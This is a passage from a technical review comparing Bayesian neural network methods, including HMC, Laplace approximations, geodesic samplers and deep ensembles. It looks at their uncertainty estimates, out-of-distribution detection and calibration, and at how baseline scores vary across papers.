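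They then turned to a case that needs no approximation. With suitable priors on the weights, an infinitely wide network is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel $k(x, x')$ gives the prior covariance between the values at two inputs. For regression, the posterior variance at a new input $x_*$ has an exact formula,

$$k(x_*,x_*) - \sum_i \beta_i(x_*)\,k(x_*,x_i),$$

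where the $x_i$ are the training inputs and the weights $\beta_i$ don't depend on the labels. The formula takes the prior variance and subtracts what the data have explained.

With the squared exponential kernel, $k(x,x') = \exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2l^2)$, the prior variance is 1 everywhere, and the amount subtracted from it shrinks with distance from the data. For a single noise-free training point, the posterior variance at distance $d$ is $1 - e^{-d^2/l^2}$, which is 0.63 at $d = l$ and 0.98 at $d = 2l$. People expect Bayesian neural networks to become more uncertain away from the data in the same way.

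With the kernel of a ReLU network, however, the prior variance grows with the squared length of the input vector, so the uncertainty depends on distance from the origin as well as distance from the data. An unfamiliar input near the origin can therefore have less uncertainty than a familiar one far from it. D'Angelo and Henning confirmed on a two-dimensional dataset with two clusters that the exact uncertainty of a wide ReLU network follows the data less closely than that of the squared exponential kernel. Finite networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) gave similar results. Networks with cosine activations, whose kernel is close to the squared exponential, did much better.

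The prior on the weights matters too. In a one-dimensional regression, the researchers compared a prior whose variance shrinks as the layer gets wider with one whose variance does not. Both posteriors fitted the data well but had very different uncertainty away from it.

Their image experiment is weaker evidence. They trained an infinitely wide ReLU network to separate pairs of MNIST digits, using 1,000 images per pair, then compared the most uncertain test digit with the least uncertain FashionMNIST image. The digit had much higher uncertainty, but even a good detector can misrank two such extreme cases.

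They also argue that good predictions and good OOD detection can conflict. On data from a periodic function, a prior that favours periodic functions gave a mean squared test error of 0.014, against 0.029 for the squared exponential kernel, though with wide error bars. The log evidence also favoured the periodic prior (−23.5 against −27.6). With that prior, the model is confident far outside the training region. This confidence is justified if the function is periodic, but it makes the uncertainty useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Choosing a prior by its evidence, as many Laplace methods do, can therefore worsen OOD detection.

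### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on an image classifier

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) have come nearest to the exact posterior of a realistic network. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, they ran HMC on a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, using 512 TPU chips and computing every gradient on the full training set of 40,960 images. Each sample took 70,248 gradient steps. They ran three independent chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. In total, this took more computation than 60 million epochs of ordinary training.

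Even this doesn't guarantee the exact posterior. About 91% of the predicted test probabilities passed a standard test of whether the chains agree, but some individual weights clearly failed it. The chains therefore seem to approximate the posterior's predictions better than its full shape in weight space.

On ordinary test images, HMC was more accurate than a deep ensemble of 50 networks. The researchers then tested the methods on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur and other corruptions at five intensities. The table shows percentages, including how often each method predicts the same class as HMC on the corrupted images. HMC's own agreement figure compares one chain with the other two.

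| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10-C | Agreement with HMC, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 70.9 | 86.0 |
| Single trained network | 83.4 | 71.0 | 72.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5 | 77.0 | 79.3 |
| Langevin sampling | 89.3 | 78.8 | 78.0 |
| Langevin, momentum and cyclical steps | 89.6 | 76.4 | 80.9 |
| Same, with preconditioning | 87.5 | 73.4 | 79.7 |

HMC loses its entire six-point lead over the single network when the images are corrupted, and the single network is better at high corruption intensities. The Langevin methods are samplers that take noisy gradient steps on mini-batches and need less computation than HMC. The plain version agrees least with HMC and is the most accurate of the three on corrupted images. Methods that matched the posterior's predictions more closely were less accurate under shift, but three methods are too few to establish a rule.

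The near-exact posterior from HMC was slightly better than the deep ensemble at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones, but it took far more computation. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, HMC's AUROC was 0.857, against 0.853 for the ensemble. With SVHN, a set of house-number images, it was 0.881 against 0.853. A detector designed for OOD inputs, which uses no distribution over weights and scores an image by its distance from the training classes in the network's feature space, reached 0.882 on CIFAR-100 and 0.991 on SVHN.

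### Weights that the training data never test

In a companion paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) explain the losses on corrupted images. They studied changes in the inputs that don't change the correct labels. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the HMC average was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for the MAP network.

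Their explanation begins with the border pixels of MNIST, many of which are black in every training image. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel is always multiplied by zero during training, so it doesn't affect the likelihood. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, its posterior is exactly its prior. MAP training sets it to zero, because weight decay shrinks it and the data have no effect on it.

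Suppose a corruption raises 100 of these pixels from 0 to 0.5, and the prior standard deviation of each weight is 0.1. The corruption then adds a random number with standard deviation $0.5 \times 0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.5$ to the input of each hidden unit in every posterior sample, but adds nothing in the MAP network.

The researchers proved a more general version, which applies when some weighted sum of the pixels has the same value in every training image and the first layer has a Gaussian prior with equal variances. In the posterior, one combination of each hidden unit's weights and bias then keeps its prior distribution, while the MAP estimate sets that combination to zero. For convolutional layers, the same holds for weighted sums over small patches of the image. When the researchers added noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least, the HMC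 average lost accuracy, while the MAP network lost hardly any.

They also tested two smaller networks, each with a single HMC chain of 100 iterations. The samples performed worst under noise, which breaks these fixed sums, and were competitive on rotated, sheared and shifted digits, where the sums mostly still hold. A convolutional network trained on MNIST and tested on house numbers did nearly 20 points worse with HMC than with MAP training.

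These untested weights are also a problem for geodesic methods. Each is a reparameterisation direction of the simplest kind, along which the Fisher metric's geodesics are straight. RLA with that metric therefore gives each weight exactly its prior distribution, as the true posterior does, and should add the same random numbers when the image is corrupted. It would then get the image wrong despite matching the posterior. The gradient metric's narrowness bias might even help here, because it shortens movement when there are many such directions.

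But the same random numbers can help detect unfamiliar images. If an image has bright pixels where every training image was black, the sampled networks' predictions will differ, which raises its uncertainty score. This may partly explain why HMC ranked unfamiliar images fairly well and classified corrupted ones badly. The unfamiliar pixels don't affect the MAP network's output, which protects its accuracy but removes a sign that the input has changed.

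### Confidence far away in ReLU networks

Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that, under mild conditions, a ReLU network becomes certain of some class as its input is multiplied by an ever larger number. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that a Gaussian over the weights limits this confidence in two-class problems. Their theorem doesn't require the Gaussian to match the true posterior accurately.

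A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear, plus a constant, within each one. Far enough along a ray from the origin, the input stays in one region, so the output grows in proportion to the distance and the confidence approaches 1. With a Gaussian over the weights, the standard deviation of the linearised output grows in proportion too. Averaging over that output gives a confidence of approximately $\sigma(|z|)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and

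$$z(x) = \frac{f(x,\theta_*)}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\,J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^{\top}}}.$$

The numerator and denominator grow at the same rate, so $z$ levels off. If only the last layer is uncertain, with mean weights $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the confidence in the limit is at most

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right),$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance.

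This limit can still be very close to 1. For a classifier with output $wx$, where the single weight $w$ is Gaussian with mean 2, the confidence levels off at 0.998 if the standard deviation is 0.5 and at 0.83 if it is 2. The wider Gaussian also lowers the confidence at $x = 1$, from 0.87 to 0.78. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a larger prior variance lowers confidence at every input in the two-class Laplace approximation, and they warn that too large a variance makes the network underconfident on familiar data.

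The bound depends on the smallest variance, which is in the direction that the data constrain most. With more data, that variance shrinks and the guarantee weakens. The theorem also concerns inputs multiplied by huge factors, but image pixels have a fixed range.

Kristiadi and colleagues state that the Gaussian need not be a posterior. The guarantee depends on the weights varying, whether or not they vary as Bayes' rule requires. The proof does not cover RLA, because RLA passes its samples through the nonlinear network and its geodesics assume smooth activations.

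### Ensembles of Bayesian networks

A deep ensemble has no spread around its members' weights, so a natural improvement is to add a local posterior around each member. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 members, built from networks trained 30 times each on two image datasets, a sentiment dataset and a molecular dataset.

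They compared SWAG (fitted here to weights from extra training), the last-layer Laplace approximation, and a refinement of last-layer Laplace. The refinement passes the Gaussian's samples through a normalizing flow, an invertible map trained to bring them closer to the true posterior of the last layer. Geodesic methods similarly transform a Gaussian to bring it closer to the posterior, but they use an exponential map, which is computed from a metric rather than learned.

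These are the test NLL values for a wide residual network, with one member meaning a single network:

| Dataset, members | No local posterior | Last-layer Laplace | Laplace with flow | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 0.222 | 0.208 | 0.199 | 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 | 0.151 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 0.149 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 | 0.139 | 0.146 | 0.148 | 0.143 |
| CIFAR-100, 1 | 1.022 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.960 |
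| CIFAR-100, 5 | 0.799 | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.802 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 | 0.755 | 0.779 | 0.805 | 0.772 |

Every local posterior improves a single network but makes an ensemble of 20 slightly worse. The flow does better than the plain Gaussian for one network but worse in the larger ensembles. On CIFAR-100 with 20 members, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.049 for the plain ensemble and 0.103 with the flow.

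The order reversed on OOD inputs, where ensembles with local posteriors had the higher AUROC. Jordahn and colleagues describe the margin as very small for ensembles of 10 or more, and the best local method varied between datasets. On the molecular data, SWAG ensembles detected OOD inputs better than plain ensembles. But ensembles whose members each used only the average weights from SWAG's extra training did better still. Part of SWAG's advantage therefore comes from centring its distribution on those average weights.

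Overly wide posteriors may explain the worse results on familiar data. When the researchers shrank the covariances of SWAG and last-layer Laplace in the larger image ensembles, the NLL improved in nearly every case. They had tuned each member's distribution separately, and an ensemble of individually calibrated networks can be underconfident. They also mention crude approximations, poor priors and the lack of reparameterisation invariance as possible causes, so a better local posterior might still help, but the study did not include a geodesic method.

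### The case for closer posteriors

Those who favour accurate posteriors can reply that HMC sampled the posterior accurately but the prior was poorly chosen. If the weights on untested pixels harm predictions, the prior should keep them small. Izmailov and colleagues proposed such a prior in their covariate-shift paper. It gives the first layer's weights the covariance $\alpha C + \epsilon I$, where $C$ is the covariance of the training inputs and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. In a direction where the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$, so the sampled weights stay near zero.

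With this prior, HMC became competitive with deep ensembles for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10. It helped little with a convolutional network on MNIST, and HMC remained worse than MAP on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. The prior should also reduce disagreement on unfamiliar images that differ from the training data in these directions. That could lower the AUROC, and tests of accuracy wouldn't detect the drop.

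Another option is to put the prior on the function itself and find weight distributions that match it. D'Angelo and Henning point out that these methods require the user to choose in advance the region of inputs where the prior should hold. The user doesn't know this region for OOD inputs.

In their HMC study, Izmailov and colleagues found that performance changed little over a wide range of prior variances. They measured this on ordinary test data, where the training data largely determine the function whatever the prior, so the result is consistent with the finding that priors with equally good fits can differ greatly away from the training data.

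Another defence is that practical approximations avoid the problem by staying close to a trained network. Deep ensembles average MAP solutions, which set the untested weights near zero. Linearised Laplace gives these weights their prior variance, but its average output is still the MAP network's, so in two-class problems corrupted pixels make it less confident without changing the predicted class. This is a good reason to use such methods, but it implies that they do well under shift partly because they differ from the posterior. The defence applies much less to RLA, which starts at the MAP estimate but moves the untested weights away from zero and uses the full network rather than a linearised one.

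Sommer and Rügamer (2026) defend sampling in *Position*, arguing that modern samplers, started from trained networks, take roughly as long as the training itself. On a small regression problem, a single chain of 1,000 samples matched an ensemble of 35 networks in log predictive density. In the results they collect from larger networks, sampling had an NLL of 0.26 and a deep ensemble 0.30 for a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights on CIFAR-10. For a vision transformer with 22 million weights on Imagenette, sampling had an NLL of 0.77 and the ensemble 0.99.

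These samplers are less exact than the HMC runs of 2021. Sommer and Rügamer recommend leaving out the accept-or-reject test in large networks, where it would reject most moves, and note that each chain explores only a local region. In a short chain, the weights that the training data don't constrain may not spread to their full prior width, which could make its predictions more robust to corrupted images than HMC's were.

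Only one of the larger results they collect concerns OOD detection. It comes from Duffield and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned 218 million of the 8 billion weights in the language model Llama 3. Sampling raised the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.95, a much larger gain than any in the image experiments above. The loss on English text also rose, from 4.20 to 4.40. The baseline was a single fine-tuned network, so the comparison doesn't show whether a few separately fine-tuned copies would have done as well.

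## Comparing the evidence across the methods

Bayes' rule does not guarantee that samples closer to the posterior give better uncertainty away from the data, so the case for these methods depends on experiments. The table covers seven methods whose inventors tested them on inputs unlike the training data.

| Method | Metric or dynamics | Largest network | Baselines include | Test away from the data | Result | Computation per sample |
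|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLA (Bergamin and colleagues) | Geodesics, gradient metric | Under 2,000 weights | MAP, sampled and linearised Laplace | Ranking images | Higher AUROC than MAP on all six pairs | A differential equation over the training data |
| RLA, Fisher (Yu and colleagues) | Geodesics, Fisher metric | 31 weights | Sampled Laplace, RLA, NUTS | Gap in one-dimensional data | Worse NLL than the gradient metric | The same, plus a linear system at every evaluation |
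| Laplace diffusion (Roy and colleagues) | Random walk guided by the GGN | 270,000 weights | MAP, SWAG, linearised Laplace | Ranking images | About equal to MAP | Lanczos iterations at every step |
| Tubular Laplace (David) | Tube along a valley | 11 million weights | MAP, SWAG, last-layer Laplace, ensemble | Ranking images | Above MAP, below the ensemble | Little, once the tube exists |
| MetricBNN (Reichlin and colleagues) | Ten learned curves | Last two layers of a ResNet-18 | RLA, ensemble | Rotated and corrupted images | Competitive NLL under mild shift | One pass through a decoder |
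| VIKING (Fadel and colleagues) | Gaussian with two variances | 21.7 million weights | MAP, IVON | Ranking images | Higher AUROC than MAP on all six pairs | A pass through the data for an exact projection |
| DIMS (Jacobsen and colleagues) | Gradient metric with gravity and friction | 44,000 weights | MAP, Laplace methods, RLA | Ranking images | About even with MAP over three seeds | An equation 25 to 100 times as long as RLA's |

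RLA (with either metric) and DIMS solve a differential equation for every sample. In the papers that introduced them, the largest network used to evaluate predictions has 44,000 weights. VIKING scaled to a network with 21.7 million weights, but its AUROC values come from much smaller networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST.

### The same baselines score differently in different papers

Jacobsen and colleagues reran RLA and linearised Laplace on the six UCI datasets that Bergamin and colleagues had used in 2023. One researcher worked on both papers. The table gives the test NLL from both papers, and its "uniform" column gives the NLL of a model that assigns every class the same probability.

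| Dataset | Uniform | MAP, 2023 | MAP, 2026 | Linearised, 2023 | Linearised, 2026 | RLA, 2023 | RLA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 1.386 | 0.975 | 0.485 | 0.875 | 5.446 | 0.454 | 0.776 |
| Glass | 1.792 | 2.084 | 1.070 | 1.365 | 4.097 | 1.047 | 2.309 |
| Ionosphere | 0.693 | 1.032 | 0.234 | 0.497 | 2.591 | 0.344 | 0.634 |
| Waveform | 1.099 | 1.076 | 0.315 | 0.640 | 1.287 | 0.459 | 0.416 |
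| Australian | 0.693 | 1.306 | 0.314 | 0.570 | 0.789 | 0.541 | 0.712 |
| Breast cancer | 0.693 | 0.225 | 0.062 | 0.327 | 1.662 | 0.176 | 0.185 |

Between the 2023 and 2026 papers, the MAP network's results improved on all six datasets, while linearised Laplace got worse on all six and RLA on five. Linearised Laplace beat uniform guessing on every dataset in the 2023 paper but did worse than uniform guessing on every dataset in the 2026 paper, so outperforming it in the newer paper is very weak evidence for a method.

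Both groups trained for 10,000 epochs with the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 0.01, then tuned the prior precision using the marginal likelihood and averaged 30 samples. But the 2023 networks had one hidden layer of 50 tanh units, while the 2026 networks had three layers of 16 SiLU units (SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU) and used 50% dropout.

Network size doesn't explain the change. On Vehicle, which has 18 inputs and four classes, the older network has about 1,150 weights and the newer one about 900. Dropout also fits poorly as an explanation, because the softmax loss curves most where a network is unsure. Other things being equal, the less confident 2026 networks should therefore have had narrower Gaussians. SiLU is a more plausible explanation. Tanh keeps every hidden activation between −1 and 1, but SiLU has no upper limit, and with large activations the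 same variance in the last layer's weights produces a larger spread of outputs.

The prior precision may matter more than any of these. Without tuning, the 2023 linearised model was 44.9% accurate on Vehicle, almost the same as the tuned 2026 model (44.3%). If tuning on the evidence brought the prior precision close to zero in 2026, as can happen in overparameterised networks, the tuned Gaussian could have been at least as wide as the untuned one from 2023. Neither paper lists the tuned values, which would help to settle this.

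Some of the 2026 failure is certainly sampling noise. With two classes, an exact average of the linearised predictions gives at least 50% to the class the MAP network chose, and never more than the MAP network gave it. Every correct prediction then has a penalty of at most 0.693, and the errors together can't cost more than they did before. On Ionosphere, where the MAP network is 90.7% accurate with an NLL of 0.234, the exact NLL is therefore at most

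$$0.907 \times 0.693 + 0.234 \approx 0.86.$$

The published value, computed from 30 samples, is 2.591. Averaging exactly over the same posterior would have removed most of the difference between this value and RLA's 0.634.

### RLA on MNIST

The discrepancy is even larger on images. In 2023 RLA had an NLL of 0.115 on MNIST. Reichlin and colleagues measured 1.11, and Jacobsen and colleagues measured 0.609 in their main experiment, which used the best of three training runs. The other two runs, reported in an appendix, gave 10.5 and 181, although RLA still classified over 90% of the digits correctly in both.

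The two experiments differ in nearly every respect. The 2023 network had under 2,000 weights and was trained on 5,000 images for 100 epochs. The 2026 network, LeNet, had 44,000 weights and was trained for 10 epochs, apparently on the full 60,000 images.

The Hessian is the most likely cause. Bergamin and colleagues computed the covariance from all 5,000 of their training images, whose 50,000 outputs could in principle constrain every weight in the network. Jacobsen and colleagues used 1,000 images. With ten classes, a GGN built from those images has curvature in at most 10,000 directions, so at least 34,000 of LeNet's 44,000 directions appear flat. The other 59,000 images may well constrain many of them, but the initial velocities don't reflect this. If the low-rank approximation leaves those directions at the prior variance, as such approximations usually do, the geodesics start much too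 fast.

The solver's relative tolerance also changed, from SciPy's default of 0.001 in the 2023 experiments to 0.0000001 in the 2026 experiments. The newer paths should therefore follow the true geodesics more closely, but they still gave worse predictions.

These differences reverse the OOD result. In the 2023 paper, RLA had a higher AUROC than the MAP network in all 12 comparisons, with and without a tuned prior, and by 0.15 on average with tuning. In the 2026 paper, it had a lower AUROC in all 18 comparisons, by 0.19 on average. Both results come from images of digits and clothing, so whether RLA improves OOD detection depends on details of the network and the Hessian that neither paper varied systematically.

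Scores for other methods also vary widely between papers. These are the AUROC values for networks trained on FashionMNIST, with MNIST as the OOD set:

| Source | MAP | Linearised Laplace | Newly proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immer and colleagues | 0.864 | 0.955 | (linearised Laplace itself) |
| Bergamin and colleagues, tuned prior | 0.715 | 0.864 | 0.921 (RLA) |
| Roy and colleagues | 0.757 | 0.625 | 0.759 (Laplace diffusion) |
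| Fadel and colleagues | 0.728 | – | 0.898 (VIKING) |
| Jacobsen and colleagues, three runs | 0.631–0.751 | 0.375–0.430 | 0.701–0.781 (DIMS) |

Linearised Laplace has both the lowest score in the table, 0.375, and the highest, 0.955. That range is far wider than any new method's gain over the MAP network. The networks, Hessian approximations and possibly the uncertainty scores differ between papers, so Immer and colleagues' 0.955 doesn't prove that their version would beat RLA or VIKING on the same network. But it suggests that a carefully fitted linearised Laplace would be a much harder baseline to beat than the ones in the later papers.

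### Wins over baselines that had already failed

Sampled and linearised Laplace failed on FashionMNIST in the main 2026 experiment and again in both repeats. Linearised Laplace was never more than 43.9% accurate, and both methods had an AUROC below 0.5 in all nine comparisons.

The apparent size of DIMS's improvement depends almost entirely on the comparison. In the main FashionMNIST experiment, its average AUROC is 0.33 higher than linearised Laplace's, 0.19 higher than RLA's, and 0.04 higher than the MAP network's. Averaged over all three runs and both training sets, its lead over the MAP network is about 0.01.

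This criticism applies less to the 2023 paper's image experiments. In those, the tuned linearised model nearly matched the accuracy of the MAP network (94.9% against 95.0% on MNIST) and had a higher AUROC on all six pairs. RLA therefore outperformed a method that worked, even if using 25 samples added some noise.

### Which comparisons are missing

Bergamin and colleagues include the MAP network in their OOD tables but leave out deep ensembles and the last-layer Laplace approximation, because they chose to focus on methods that treat all the weights as uncertain. That is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the geometry, but by their own account it leaves out the two strongest alternatives. The same paper calls last-layer Laplace "*de facto* the only current method competitive with *ensembles*".

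Jacobsen and colleagues also omit both, and they report the MAP network's AUROC values only in the appendix. In discussing the banana data, they argue that a single point estimate "provides no valid uncertainty quantification out-of-domain". One network has no disagreement to measure, but the entropy of its class probabilities still ranks images well enough to match DIMS over three runs. A user who wants to detect unfamiliar images therefore has little reason to exclude the MAP network.

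The choice of training run matters too. The main experiment happened to use the worst calibrated of the three MAP networks. Its ECE on FashionMNIST was 0.067, against 0.009 and 0.011 for the others, and its NLL on MNIST was more than twice theirs. This was also the run in which DIMS did best relative to the MAP network.

Yu and colleagues compare the Fisher metric with near-exact sampling. This is the right test of whether the method approximates the posterior, but it doesn't show whether the method beats simpler alternatives. David's OOD tests are the most useful for that, because they include the MAP network, last-layer Laplace, SWAG and a five-member ensemble. The ensemble had the highest AUROC on both CIFAR datasets, with last-layer Laplace only 0.01 behind on CIFAR-100.

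### Better ranking often came with worse calibration

The next table shows cases from these papers in which a method had a higher AUROC than the MAP network. ECE measures calibration on ordinary test images, in percentage points.

| Training set → OOD set | Method | ECE, MAP | ECE, method | AUROC, MAP | AUROC, method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → EMNIST, 2023 | RLA | 1.1 | 2.5 | 0.851 | 0.917 |
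| FashionMNIST → MNIST, 2023 | RLA | 1.7 | 3.1 | 0.715 | 0.921 |
| MNIST → EMNIST, 2026 | DIMS | 0.8 | 3.5 | 0.877 | 0.961 |
| FashionMNIST → MNIST, 2026 | DIMS | 6.7 | 14.9 | 0.699 | 0.781 |
| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | Last-layer Laplace | 9.5 | 36.4 | 0.803 | 0.874 |
| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | Tubular Laplace | 9.5 | 1.7 | 0.803 | 0.826 |

Only the tubular method improved both AUROC and calibration on familiar images, and David tuned the width of its tube on validation data. In the other rows, AUROC rose but calibration got worse, so a user who cares about both would have to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

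Calibration on shifted data with correct labels would be more informative than either score, but the papers report little of it. For OOD images, Bergamin and colleagues and Jacobsen and colleagues report only AUROC, which is a ranking metric. The OOD results in the table for Laplace diffusion, VIKING and the tubular method also measure ranking. Reichlin and colleagues measured NLL on rotated digits and corrupted photographs, but their baselines were weak.

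The gap in the one-dimensional regression data is a small exception, because the held-out points there have known targets. Yu and colleagues scored predictions at these points. The other two groups judged the same gap from plots, although they could have computed an NLL from what they already had.

### Computation and scale

These AUROC gains are hard to interpret without knowing what other methods could achieve with the same computation. The obvious alternative is to train more networks and average their predictions.

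LeNet trained for only 10 epochs. If the solver uses the whole training set, at about six passes per step, two steps of one path take more computation than training another LeNet. A path of 100 steps would take as much computation as training 60 extra networks, and DIMS averaged 100 such paths. If the solver used only the 1,000 images from the Hessian estimate, 100 steps would take about as much computation as training one extra network. But a path at such tight tolerances probably needs more than 100 steps, so this would still save no computation. For comparison, Yu and colleagues counted thousands of evaluations per sample with the gradient metric on a network of 31 weights.

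On the UCI datasets, by contrast, sampling could well take less compute than training new networks. Training took 10,000 epochs, so a path would need about 1,700 steps to use as many passes through the data as one new network. Testing an ensemble with the same total compute would be simple on datasets this small.

David comes closest to comparing the methods by their computation. He reports that the tubular method matches a deep ensemble's ECE with a fifth of the training compute. That fraction compares one training run with five and leaves out the work of building the tube, which includes a Lanczos calculation at every point of the spine. The algorithm also stores a basis of steep directions at every point. For his CIFAR-100 settings (40 points, 30 directions and 11 million weights), this comes to about 13 billion numbers, or 53 gigabytes in single precision, compared with about 0.2 gigabytes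 for five separate networks.

The comparisons also come from a fairly small group of researchers. The reruns of RLA by Yu and colleagues, Reichlin and colleagues, and Jacobsen and colleagues all appear in papers proposing an alternative to it, and these researchers had no obvious reason to spend as long tuning RLA as their own methods. Less tuning may explain part of RLA's decline since 2023, which is a reason not to treat the reruns as a refutation.

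### The case for the methods

Defenders of geodesic methods can point to results that hold despite most of these problems. In both papers, RLA was more accurate than linearised Laplace on all six UCI datasets and with every image network. Yu and colleagues, working independently, also found that RLA had a far better NLL than sampled Laplace on the regression data. DIMS had a higher AUROC than RLA and both older Laplace methods in all 18 comparisons. It would be surprising if curved paths did better by chance across so many different networks and datasets.

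This is good evidence that following the loss surface produces better networks than stepping off it in a straight line, but weaker evidence about uncertainty. In the 2026 runs, RLA had a worse NLL than linearised Laplace with four of the six image networks despite its higher accuracy, which means its wrong predictions had extremely high confidence. It also had a lower AUROC than linearised Laplace for MNIST networks in two of the three runs. For DIMS the pattern is consistent, but all the methods it beats in those 18 comparisons also do worse than the MAP network.

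The other defence is that these methods will come to need less computation. Bergamin and colleagues expect large savings from a solver designed for their equation, and Jacobsen and colleagues suggest tailored or stochastic solvers. Savings are probably possible, since both groups used general-purpose solvers and the 2026 tolerances seem stricter than an approximate posterior needs. But to compete with retraining LeNet, a solver would have to finish a path in fewer than ten passes through the data. Small random batches are the most direct way to reduce the number of passes, but in 2023 RLA lost its advantage on MNIST when it used them.

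Faster solvers would be most valuable for large pretrained networks, where training four more copies is too expensive. RLA and DIMS are still far from that scale if they move all the weights. Gegenfurtner and colleagues handled a larger image generator by moving only its first layer, and the same restriction could make geodesics practical in a large classifier. Last-layer Laplace would then be a direct alternative, since it also leaves most of the network fixed and doesn't require solving a differential equation.
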